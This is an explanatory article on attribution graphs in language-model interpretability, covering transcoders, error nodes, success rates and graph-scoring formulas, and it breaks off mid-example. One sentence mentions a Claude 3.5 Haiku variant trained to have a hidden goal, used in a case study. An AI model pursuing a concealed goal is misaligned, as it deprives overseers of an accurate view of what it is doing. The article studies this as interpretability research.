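# How much of a language model's computation attribution graphs explain

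## How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes from one prompt to one piece of output. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, concepts active inside the model, and possible outputs. The edges show how strongly each node raises or lowers the ones after it. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to describe the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can understand.

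Researchers at Anthropic published the current form of the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains it using a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for drawing attribution graphs of open models, with a web interface on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the internals of language models.

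To make an attribution graph, researchers first build a more readable stand-in for parts of the language model, then draw the stand-in's computation instead of depicting the model directly. How much the graph explains therefore depends on what the stand-in captures and which parts of the model the researchers chose not to replace.

### Inside the language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A public graph on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* shows that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, splits the same prompt into 11 tokens: a marker for the start of the text, "Fact", the colon, and each of the eight remaining words.

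The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. This running sum, one for each token position, is the residual stream. Attention layers add information from other positions, and an attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each position draws from each earlier one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. In the Dallas prompt, the model forms its prediction at the word "is", so anything it computed at "Dallas" has to get there through attention.

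A model could name the capital of the state containing Dallas by retrieving two facts in turn: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have learned from its training text that sentences about Dallas and capitals tend to end in "Austin", and answer without first identifying Texas. The output is the same in both cases, so we can only tell which happened by examining the intermediate steps.

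Those steps are hard to read from individual neurons because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this in part to superposition, the hypothesis that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. So even if a model represents Texas, it is unlikely to have a neuron specific to Texas.

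### Features and transcoders

Researchers answer this problem with a sparse dictionary, a second and much simpler network that they train on the activity of the first. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the paper that describes the open library, write its general form in two lines. The dictionary takes in a vector $h$ of the model's activity, computes a longer vector $z$, and from $z$ tries to reproduce some target activity $h'$:

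$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The first matrix is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The function $f$ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive ones too. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. There are often at least 32 times as many features as entries in $h$, and training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token. Because there are so many features and so few are active at once, each can respond to just one thing. Researchers identify it by collecting the passages of text that activate the feature most and checking which output tokens the feature promotes. Ameisen and colleagues found that features near the bottom and top of the model were easiest to label. Many near the bottom respond to a specific word, and many near the top promote one and get labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are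 more abstract and take more work to label.

A dictionary's use depends on what it is trained to reproduce. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reproduces its own input, so it shows which concepts are present at one point in the model but not how the model computed them. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and reproduces that layer's output. It computes the output differently from the layer, using features that researchers can follow more easily than the layer's neurons, which are too hard to interpret.

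The 2025 Anthropic papers use a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ the true output of that layer's MLP. The CLT computes features from the first and an estimate $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ of the second:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

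JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The sum in the second equation makes the transcoder cross-layer, because a feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and writes to the estimated MLP output of that layer and every later one. Keeping only the term $\ell' = \ell$ gives a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs), each of which writes only to its own layer.

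The training loss balances accuracy against sparsity. Its first term is the squared distance between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers. Its second term is a penalty that rises with each feature's activation and then levels off, so it is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

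Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) let features write to multiple layers in order to shorten the graph. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so information needed in later layers has to be amplified along the way to avoid being drowned out. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) represent each round of amplification as another feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features in the PLT graph, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. Long chains are tedious to read, and a single missing feature in the middle breaks them. But the CLT can also leave out interactions between features. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The CLT graph shows none of this reinforcement, so if the original model also works this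 way, the CLT graph is less accurate than the PLT graph.

CLTs also take more compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, and that training one with 5 million features on the 9-billion version takes about 3,844 hours. Much of the open work has used PLTs instead, including the public Gemma graph of the Dallas prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on the older model GPT-2 in a joint review published in August 2025 by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. CLTs generally performed better, even with the same number of parameters, but PLTs were not dramatically worse.

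Researchers still disagree about whether the dictionary is needed. Ameisen and colleagues used raw neurons as a baseline, ignoring the weakly active ones, and both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed the neurons. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that MLP neurons form as sparse a basis as SAE features, that about a hundred of them are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement, and that redoing one of the Anthropic case studies with neurons gives much the same result. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the later paper makes its main comparison with SAEs rather than transcoders and also reports that neurons tend to be harder to interpret.

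### The replacement model and its local version

Once a transcoder is trained, researchers can run the language model with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's reconstruction, which gives the replacement model. Attention still runs as usual, but each reconstruction slightly distorts the input to later layers, and the distortions compound. For the 18-layer model with the largest CLT, the replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To exclude trivial cases, Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the set was fairly hard.

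A replacement model that gives a different answer from the original half the time is a poor guide to how the original reached its answer. So researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they want to study, valid only for that prompt. They run the original model on the prompt once, record what happens, and then make two changes to the replacement model.

Researchers first freeze whatever would make the interactions between features nonlinear. They hold the attention patterns constant at their values from the recorded run, and do the same with the normalisation denominators, the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream before passing it to a layer.

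The second change is to add the errors back. At each layer and each token position, the difference between what the MLP produced and what the transcoder reconstructed,

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell},$$

goes into the local replacement model as a fixed quantity. Each such quantity becomes an error node. With the errors in place, every activation and every logit matches the original exactly.

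### Edges

The graph of the local replacement model has four types of node: token embeddings, active features, error nodes and output logits. Hanna and colleagues' library adds output nodes for the most likely next tokens, stopping at ten tokens or 95% of the probability, whichever comes first.

Freezing pays off at this stage. Once attention and normalisation are constants, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold on each feature, and the direct effect of one node on another becomes a simple product:

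$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight that connects it to the target. For PLTs, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out, the weight has three factors: the source's decoder vector (what it writes), the frozen map that carries this through the model, and the target's encoder vector (what it looks for). For a CLT one adds up such products over all the layers to which the source writes before the target reads:

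$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The frozen map $J$ is a sum over every route from the source's position to the target's. At each layer, a route either continues unchanged along the residual stream or moves to another token position through an attention head (a unit of the attention layer) and is scaled by the frozen attention weight. The edge from a feature at "Dallas" to a feature at "is" adds up all the routes through attention that connect them without passing through another MLP.

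Because everything is linear, a feature's incoming edges add up to its preactivation, the value before the threshold is applied. Suppose, for example, that a Texas feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "say Austin" feature, which gives the edge between them a value of 2. If features for the word "capital" contribute another 1.5 and an error node contributes 0.7, the preactivation of "say Austin" is 4.2. The graph accounts for all of this value, but one sixth of it comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret.

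### From the raw graph to the Dallas diagram

The raw graph is too large to look at. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt gives more than two thousand feature nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of edges. They prune the graph by removing the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. Their default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

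People do most of the remaining work. A researcher goes through the nodes in an interactive viewer, reads the text examples for each feature, labels it, and groups features with similar roles into a supernode. Which roles count as similar depends on the prompt. In a graph for completing the acronym of a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues found three features that responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They grouped the three because the acronym depended only on the word starting with D and because all three fed the same later nodes. Some groupings are looser. A supernode for Michael Jordan, in a prompt about his sport, included features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the player. An arrow between two supernodes is a weighted average of the edges between their members.

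For the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues grouped features into supernodes such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Dallas features promote the Texas features, and the features for the word "capital" promote "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin", which raises the logit of the answer. A shortcut also runs from Dallas towards Austin without passing through Texas, so the answer to the opening question is that the model uses both lookup and memorised association. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before they tested them on the original model, where replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

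In the 2025 joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report the same two routes in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model than the commercial one, using a slightly reworded prompt. They also describe such graphs as "execution traces". The Dallas graph records how the model found this capital for this one prompt, but it does not directly show how the model stores capitals in general.

The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites an estimate that an experienced tracer needs about two hours per prompt to draw the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a method that reduces the manual labour, but it starts from a finished graph and cannot recover anything the graph lacks.

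### Where computation can drop out

The local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly by construction, so the match does not show that the graph explains the answer. If a transcoder had no features at all, its reconstruction would be zero everywhere and each error node would contain the entire output of its MLP. The local replacement model would still give "Austin" exactly the same logit as the original, but the graph would explain almost nothing. A better transcoder moves some of the computation from the error nodes into features, and the match stays exact.

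Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node ends there. If the dictionary had never learned a Texas feature, for example, the Texas step would be inside error nodes. A reader would see the direct path from Dallas to Austin and some unlabelled input with no source, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had only memorised the association. The error nodes would at least show that something was missing. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* defines its graph with nodes for embeddings, features and logits but none for errors, so a graph drawn to that definition would not show the gap.

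The graph does not mark other losses this way. Because attention is frozen, the Dallas graph shows what attention carried to the word "is" but not why the model attended to "Dallas". *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents a Dallas graph that addresses this with extra nodes for attention. That graph is based on work by the OpenMOSS group and is available for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. The standard graph also contains only active features, so if one feature mattered by keeping another inactive, the inactive one is missing.

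Pruning makes the graph easier to read but further reduces how much of the model's behaviour it explains. With Ameisen and colleagues' default settings, pruning loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explained.

Researchers then condense the pruned graph into a diagram of a few boxes, which leaves out most of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues call their published diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Some of the omissions are deliberate. In an addition problem, features that represent "this is a math problem" are necessary for the answer but uninteresting, so researchers usually leave them out. Ameisen and colleagues therefore chose not to measure how far the simplified diagrams suffice to explain the output. The scores they report are for the much larger graphs from which the diagrams are drawn.

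## On how many prompts a graph explains the answer

The Dallas graph is one of the method's successes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to quantify precisely. The estimate is a share of prompts, so it doesn't mean that graphs explain a quarter of the model's computation.

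### Where the one-quarter figure comes from

The figure dates from March 2025 and concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues studied using a CLT with 30 million features. For one case study, they instead used a version of Haiku trained to have a hidden goal and a CLT with 10 million features. They don't say whether the one-quarter figure covers those prompts, or how many prompts they tried in total.

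The researchers chose the prompts themselves and gave no rule for choosing them. In at least one case study, on whether Haiku's written reasoning matches its internal computation, they had a clear guess about the result before they looked. They also judged the graphs themselves, without outside raters or a written definition of "satisfying".

The same team was much more explicit about the 50% match between the replacement model and the original. Ameisen and colleagues gave a sampling rule for it, and a computer can check whether two tokens match, so anyone with the model and the transcoder could repeat the measurement. The one-quarter figure is harder to pin down because a person has to judge whether each graph gives insight. It is best read as an informal warning from the people with the most experience of the method. They present only successes in the paper, and they want readers to know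 that failures were about three times as common.

Lindsey and colleagues list the kinds of prompt on which they expect to learn little in their limitations section. A graph explains one output token, so it is poorly suited to an answer whose reasoning runs over several sentences with no single decisive word. They had not scaled the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, and long prompts or long chains of internal steps also produce graphs that are hard to follow. The method also works poorly on obscure names, disguised wording, and questions about why a model did not do something, such as refuse a harmful request. When the answer copies an earlier word, the graph shows little besides an edge from that word to the output.

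The Dallas prompt avoids all of these problems. It is about ten tokens long, the answer is one word, the reasoning takes two steps, and Dallas is a famous city. Many chatbot conversations pass a hundred tokens within a few messages, so the one-quarter figure has little bearing on them.

### Some insight, a full account and a random prompt

The one-quarter figure supports only the claim that researchers learned something about a prompt from its graph. It doesn't show that the graph fully accounted for the answer, or that graphs would do as well on prompts picked at random.

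A graph can give some insight into an answer without fully explaining it, so whether it counts as a success depends on how much insight one finds satisfying. In one of the paper's medical prompts, Lindsey and colleagues described a 45-year-old man with fatigue, mild breathlessness and slightly swollen ankles, and asked Haiku which one symptom to check for next. Haiku chose chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart. But the coronary features received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, and the researchers could not tell whether Haiku was weighing the two diagnoses against each other. They learned which conditions Haiku had represented, but not why it chose chest pain.

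Lindsey and colleagues caution that even in their clear successes, their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In its summary of the research for general readers, Anthropic likewise says that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts. The case studies establish that certain mechanisms exist in certain examples, but other mechanisms probably operate in the same examples without appearing in the diagrams.

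Lindsey and colleagues call their cases a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. The success rate on random prompts is probably lower than a quarter, because they would include the long, obscure and many-stepped prompts on which the method does badly. But the rate could also be higher, depending on how success is defined. Ordinary text contains many easy tokens, such as the second half of a common name, and their graphs might be simple to read. Such a graph could count as a success because it is clear, or as a failure because nobody learned anything from it.

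### Planned words in poems

Lindsey and colleagues also report a narrower rate, for rhyming poems. They gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, so Haiku had candidate rhymes before it began the second line, rather than finding one only at the end. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". Steering the same features at other tokens had no effect.

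"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in about half of the poems it investigated and suggests two explanations for the other half. The cross-layer transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan. If the transcoder lacked the features, the graph leaves out a step the model took, and the method failed on that poem. If the model was improvising, a graph without planned words is correct.

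"About half" is clearer than "about a quarter", because a planned-word feature is either active at the line break or not. But there is again no count of poems and no rule for choosing them. The rate also covers only one mechanism, so a poem can count towards the half even if most of its graph is unexplained.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They call something planning only if an internal representation of a future word both causes the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it (backward planning).

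Their simplest task uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model can only choose reliably between "a" and "an" if it has already represented the noun. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". The graphs contained features for the planned noun. When a model had correctly written "an", setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had failed to write "an", multiplying them by five made "an" more likely, but multiplying random features did not.

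These graphs are successes by most standards, but they are far from complete. Even when the model correctly chose "an", only a modest share of the influence on the output ran through the planning features. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest runs through features that promote an article without favouring "a" or "an". When the correct answer was "a", changing the planning features had almost no effect.

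For the poems, they had a larger Qwen model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, asked each of the five models to complete the couplets, and drew graphs for up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In the larger models, they found a readable circuit that involves little planning. Near the end of the second line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it has to rhyme with.

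They then swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line for those of another couplet. The larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of up to about 60%, so there was some forward planning. To test for backward planning, they took the second lines written with and without the swap, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model fill it in. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the line written under steering did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line did. Features for a specific upcoming word appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

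These results make it more plausible that some of Haiku's poems had no planned-word features because Haiku had not planned. They aren't conclusive, because Haiku is a different model and the Qwen transcoders can miss features too. One could check Haiku without a transcoder by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a particular word or rhyme from the model's activity, and then intervening on what the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen say their definition of planning allows this, but they insist on the intervention because a probe can often detect information that the model never uses.

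Their main results are rates of rhyming and of response to steering, not the share of graphs that gave a clear explanation. But they identified planning features by a written rule instead of by eye. The rule required a feature to be active on the last token of the prompt and either to promote the planned word or to have that word in at least five of its ten top text examples. Other researchers can apply such a rule to new prompts, which they cannot do with a standard like "satisfying insight".

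### Detecting errors without reading the graph

An attribution graph may contain useful information even if nobody can read it. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, an ICLR 2026 paper, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to find mistakes in a model's written reasoning. The classifier uses only numerical summaries of the model's attribution graphs, so the features don't need labels.

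The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Meta, and replaced each of its MLPs with a per-layer transcoder. The model worked step by step through logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and school maths problems from GSM8K, a standard collection. A program marked each step of the logic and arithmetic problems as correct or incorrect. A larger Llama model did the marking for GSM8K, and the researchers checked a substantial part of it by hand.

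They then drew a graph for each step, pruned it to the nodes and edges that carried most of the influence (80%, for example), and reduced it to a list of numbers. These included how many features remained, how active and influential they were, which layers they were in, and how densely they were connected. The classifier, which combines many small decision trees, learned from these numbers to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

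In the table, AUROC is the percentage chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen incorrect step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 50. The alternatives that Zhao and colleagues tested use the model's output probabilities or its raw internal activity. The last column gives the share of correct steps that the graph classifier wrongly flags when set to catch 95% of errors.

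| Problems | AUROC, graph classifier | AUROC, best alternative | Correct steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.87 | 58.81 | 79.17% |
| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 76.45 | 37.09% |
| GSM8K | 70.17 | 62.55 | 79.61% |

The graph classifier beat every alternative on all three sets. But on GSM8K, the most realistic one, catching 95% of the errors means also flagging about four in five correct steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes too much computation for everyday checking.

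The signs of error differed between kinds of problem. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the best alternative, and one trained on GSM8K scored 45.77 on logic, worse than guessing. Training on all three sets together restored the GSM8K score to 70.62, so one classifier could learn the signs of error for several kinds of problem at once.

It is also unclear how much the tracing contributed. When the researchers removed the numbers that describe how the graph is connected, the arithmetic score fell only from 92.47 to 90.89. Removing those that describe the activation and influence of individual nodes lowered it further, to 88.31. Only influence comes from tracing, and the main comparison doesn't include a classifier given the same feature activations without a graph. Some of the gain may therefore come from the transcoders alone.

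In one example, Zhao and colleagues went back to reading features. Asked to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers used its most informative numbers to find a highly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. They present this as a proof of concept. They needed to understand only one feature to correct the mistake, so a graph can be useful without giving "satisfying insight" into the whole answer.

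### Graphs since March 2025

None of the later work discussed here updates the one-quarter figure, though an update may exist elsewhere. People had already generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025, according to the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues. The review describes the graphs from replications on small open models as generally sensible, with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces. It also reports that "in many cases" there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits, but gives no figure.

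Independent researchers have begun to state how they choose their cases. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, draws graphs for 20 responses from three small open models. The researchers balanced the sample across the models but picked responses with high scores for inattention, so it doesn't represent responses in general. They looked for concepts that recur across graphs and didn't judge whether each graph explains its response. They also describe the graphs as descriptive rather than causal. Seven of the 20 responses came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, for which the researchers had no compatible transcoders. They ran the text of those responses through Qwen3-1.7B instead, so the seven graphs show how a different model processes the response.

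### What a checkable success rate would need

To measure how often graphs explain the answer, researchers would first have to define which prompts the rate covers. They could, for example, draw random tokens from a public collection of conversations and report results separately for short and long prompts. They would count every prompt in the sample, including those whose graphs they gave up on. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* covers only two-step factual questions like the Dallas one, in a single model, so a success rate from its prompts would not apply to code or dialogue.

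They would also need to write down what counts as success before they see any graphs, with separate standards for some insight and for a full account. One workable standard is whether a rater can use the graph to predict how the model's answer will change if someone suppresses a given group of features. The rater writes down the prediction, and a second person runs the experiment on the original model. In the Dallas example, suppressing the Dallas features made Haiku name other state capitals, as one would expect from the graph. The prediction should concern the model's output, because Lindsey and colleagues warn that their intervention method guarantees some of the effects on internal features.

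A correct prediction means little if interfering with any features would have changed the answer in the same way. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* therefore compares its labelled groups of features with matched random groups, and a success rate would need a similar control. The paper's decision thresholds, however, were adjusted repeatedly on pilot examples, with no formal test of how much the results depend on them. Researchers can adjust thresholds on practice prompts, but they should fix them before testing the prompts that count toward the success rate.

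At least two people who had no part in building the graphs should rate each one independently and report how often they agree. Reading one graph can take Lindsey and colleagues more than an hour, so two raters spending one to two hours on each of 100 graphs would need 200 to 400 hours. The raters would also need a common time limit, because someone who can't make sense of a graph after one hour may understand it after five.

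Automation could reduce the effort required. *ADAG* (2026) introduces a pipeline that automatically groups nodes and describes the groups. It scores descriptions by people and by language models on the same measures, which would let researchers check whether a machine can replace a human rater. But the scores apply to descriptions of individual groups, and accurate descriptions may still not explain the answer.

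Finally, the number of prompts determines how precise the rate can be. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ random prompts are successes, a standard 95% interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With 25 successes in 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 34%. With 5 successes in 20 it runs from 11% to 47%, and with 100 in 400 from 21% to 29%. These intervals account only for chance in sampling the prompts. They don't correct for hand-picked prompts or disagreement between raters. Nobody can calculate an interval for Anthropic's estimate, because it isn't based on a count or a random sample.

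Measuring progress takes even more prompts. Suppose a new transcoder raised the success rate from 25% to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need a separate set of about 330 random prompts for each transcoder. They would probably need fewer if they tested both transcoders on the same prompts.

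## How the explained share of a graph is calculated

Anthropic's one-quarter figure is a share of prompts. Researchers also have four common ways to measure how much of the computation behind an answer their tools capture. Reconstruction error and top-token match test the transcoder, while the completeness and replacement scores test the graph for a particular prompt.

| Measure | Question | What researchers test | Perfect value |
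|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | How much of the MLP outputs does the transcoder miss? | The transcoder, on a large sample of text | 0 |
| Top-token match | How often does the replacement model make the same prediction as the original? | The replacement model, with no errors added back | 100% |
| Completeness score | How much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than error? | One graph | 1 |
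| Replacement score | How much of the influence on the output can a reader follow back to the prompt? | One graph | 1 |

### Testing the transcoder

Researchers often report reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, a paper on training CLTs for the open model Qwen3-8B-Base, define it for layer $\ell$ as

$$\mathrm{FVU}^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert y^{\ell} - \bar{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2\right]}$$

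Here $y^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction, $\bar{y}^{\ell}$ is the layer's average output, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. If the true outputs have an average squared distance of 50 from the layer's average output and 10 from their reconstructions, the FVU is 0.2. A transcoder that always returned the average output would have an FVU of 1.

The overall figure is the average over layers, which can hide large differences between them. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer the same number of active features, the transcoder missed more than 40% of the variance in some middle layers and less than 4% in the last. They also leave out tokens with extremely large activity, almost all of which are the first token of a text, although an attribution graph still has nodes at that position.

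FVU treats every part of an MLP output the same, whether or not later layers use it. Suppose a transcoder captures 95% of the variance at the word "Dallas", but the missing 5% contains the information that Dallas is in Texas. The FVU is only 5%, yet the graph has no step for Texas. Conversely, a large error doesn't make the graph worse if no later layer uses the part of the output that is wrong.

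For the FVU, the transcoder receives the original model's activity at every layer, so a mistake at one layer can't affect the next. In the top-token test it can. Researchers run the replacement model on $n$ prompts and count how often its most likely next token $\hat{k}_i$ is the same as the original's, $k_i$:

$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{k}_i = k_i\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because a single error anywhere in the computation can severely degrade the result. Distortions from earlier layers also give the transcoder inputs unlike those it was trained on.

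The test compares only the top token. If the original model gives "Austin" a probability of 41% and "Houston" 40%, a tiny distortion can cause a mismatch. A much larger distortion that lowers "Austin" from 75% to 30% still counts as a match if "Austin" stays in first place.

Researchers have to look at a graph's edges to find out how much it leaves unexplained. The match rate doesn't describe any particular graph, because researchers draw graphs from the local replacement model, whose output always matches the original model's. A match rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of each graph is missing.

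### From edges to influence

Both graph scores depend on how much each node influences the output, directly or through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues first convert the value of each edge into a share of its target's total input. Write $v_{s \to t}$ for the value of the edge from source $s$ to target $t$. The share is

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|v_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |v_{s' \to t}|}$$

The vertical bars remove minus signs, so an edge that suppresses its target counts as much as one of equal size that promotes it. For the earlier "say Austin" feature, with inputs of 2 from Texas, 1.5 from "capital" and 0.7 from error, the shares are 0.476, 0.357 and 0.167. The shares for each node with inputs add up to 1. The shares for all nodes form the matrix $A$, which has a row for each target and a column for each source.

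The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. If a Dallas feature supplies half the input to a Texas feature, and the Texas feature supplies 0.476 of the input to "say Austin", that path has a strength of 0.238. Multiplying $A$ by itself adds up all such two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix $B$ covers paths of every length:

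$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. To see why the closed form is correct, let $S = I + A + A^2 + \cdots$. This sum is finite because edges only run forward through the model, so every power of $A$ higher than the length of the longest path is zero. Multiplying $S$ by $A$ turns each term into the next one, so $AS = S - I$. This rearranges to $(I - A)S = I$, so $S$ is the inverse of $I - A$. $B$ is $S$ without its first term, so $B = (I - A)^{-1} - I$.

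A graph can have several output nodes, one for each likely next token. The influence of node $s$ is then an average over the outputs, weighted by their probabilities $p_t$:

$$q_s = \sum_{t} p_t\, B_{ts}$$

This assumes that the probabilities of the outputs in the graph are scaled to add up to 1. Researchers differ in which outputs they include. Zhuo and colleagues score only the most likely token, while the library by Hanna and colleagues normally includes several and also lets users trace the difference between two tokens. The same prompt can therefore get different scores depending on which outputs are included.

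A node's influence is the probability that a random walk through the graph passes through it. The walk starts at the output and moves backwards. At each node, it follows one incoming edge, chosen at random with a probability equal to the edge's share. It ends when it reaches a node with no inputs, which is either a token of the prompt or an error node.

### The two scores in a small graph

The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's tokens, so it equals the probability that the walk ends at a token instead of an error node:

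$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{tokens}} q_s$$

The completeness score starts from $f_v$, the share of node $v$'s input that comes from tokens and features. It averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v q_v f_v}{\sum_v q_v}$$

In the version Zhuo and colleagues write out, the sums cover the features and the output, which are the only nodes with inputs. The output has a weight of 1.

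Consider a graph with one token, two features and one output. The output takes 0.7 of its input from feature F2, 0.2 from error and 0.1 straight from the token. F2 takes 0.6 from feature F1 and 0.4 from error. F1 takes 0.9 from the token and 0.1 from error. Five paths lead to the output:

| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| Token → output | 0.1 |
| Token → F1 → F2 → output | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378 |
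| Error → output | 0.2 |
| Error → F2 → output | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| Error → F1 → F2 → output | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.042 |

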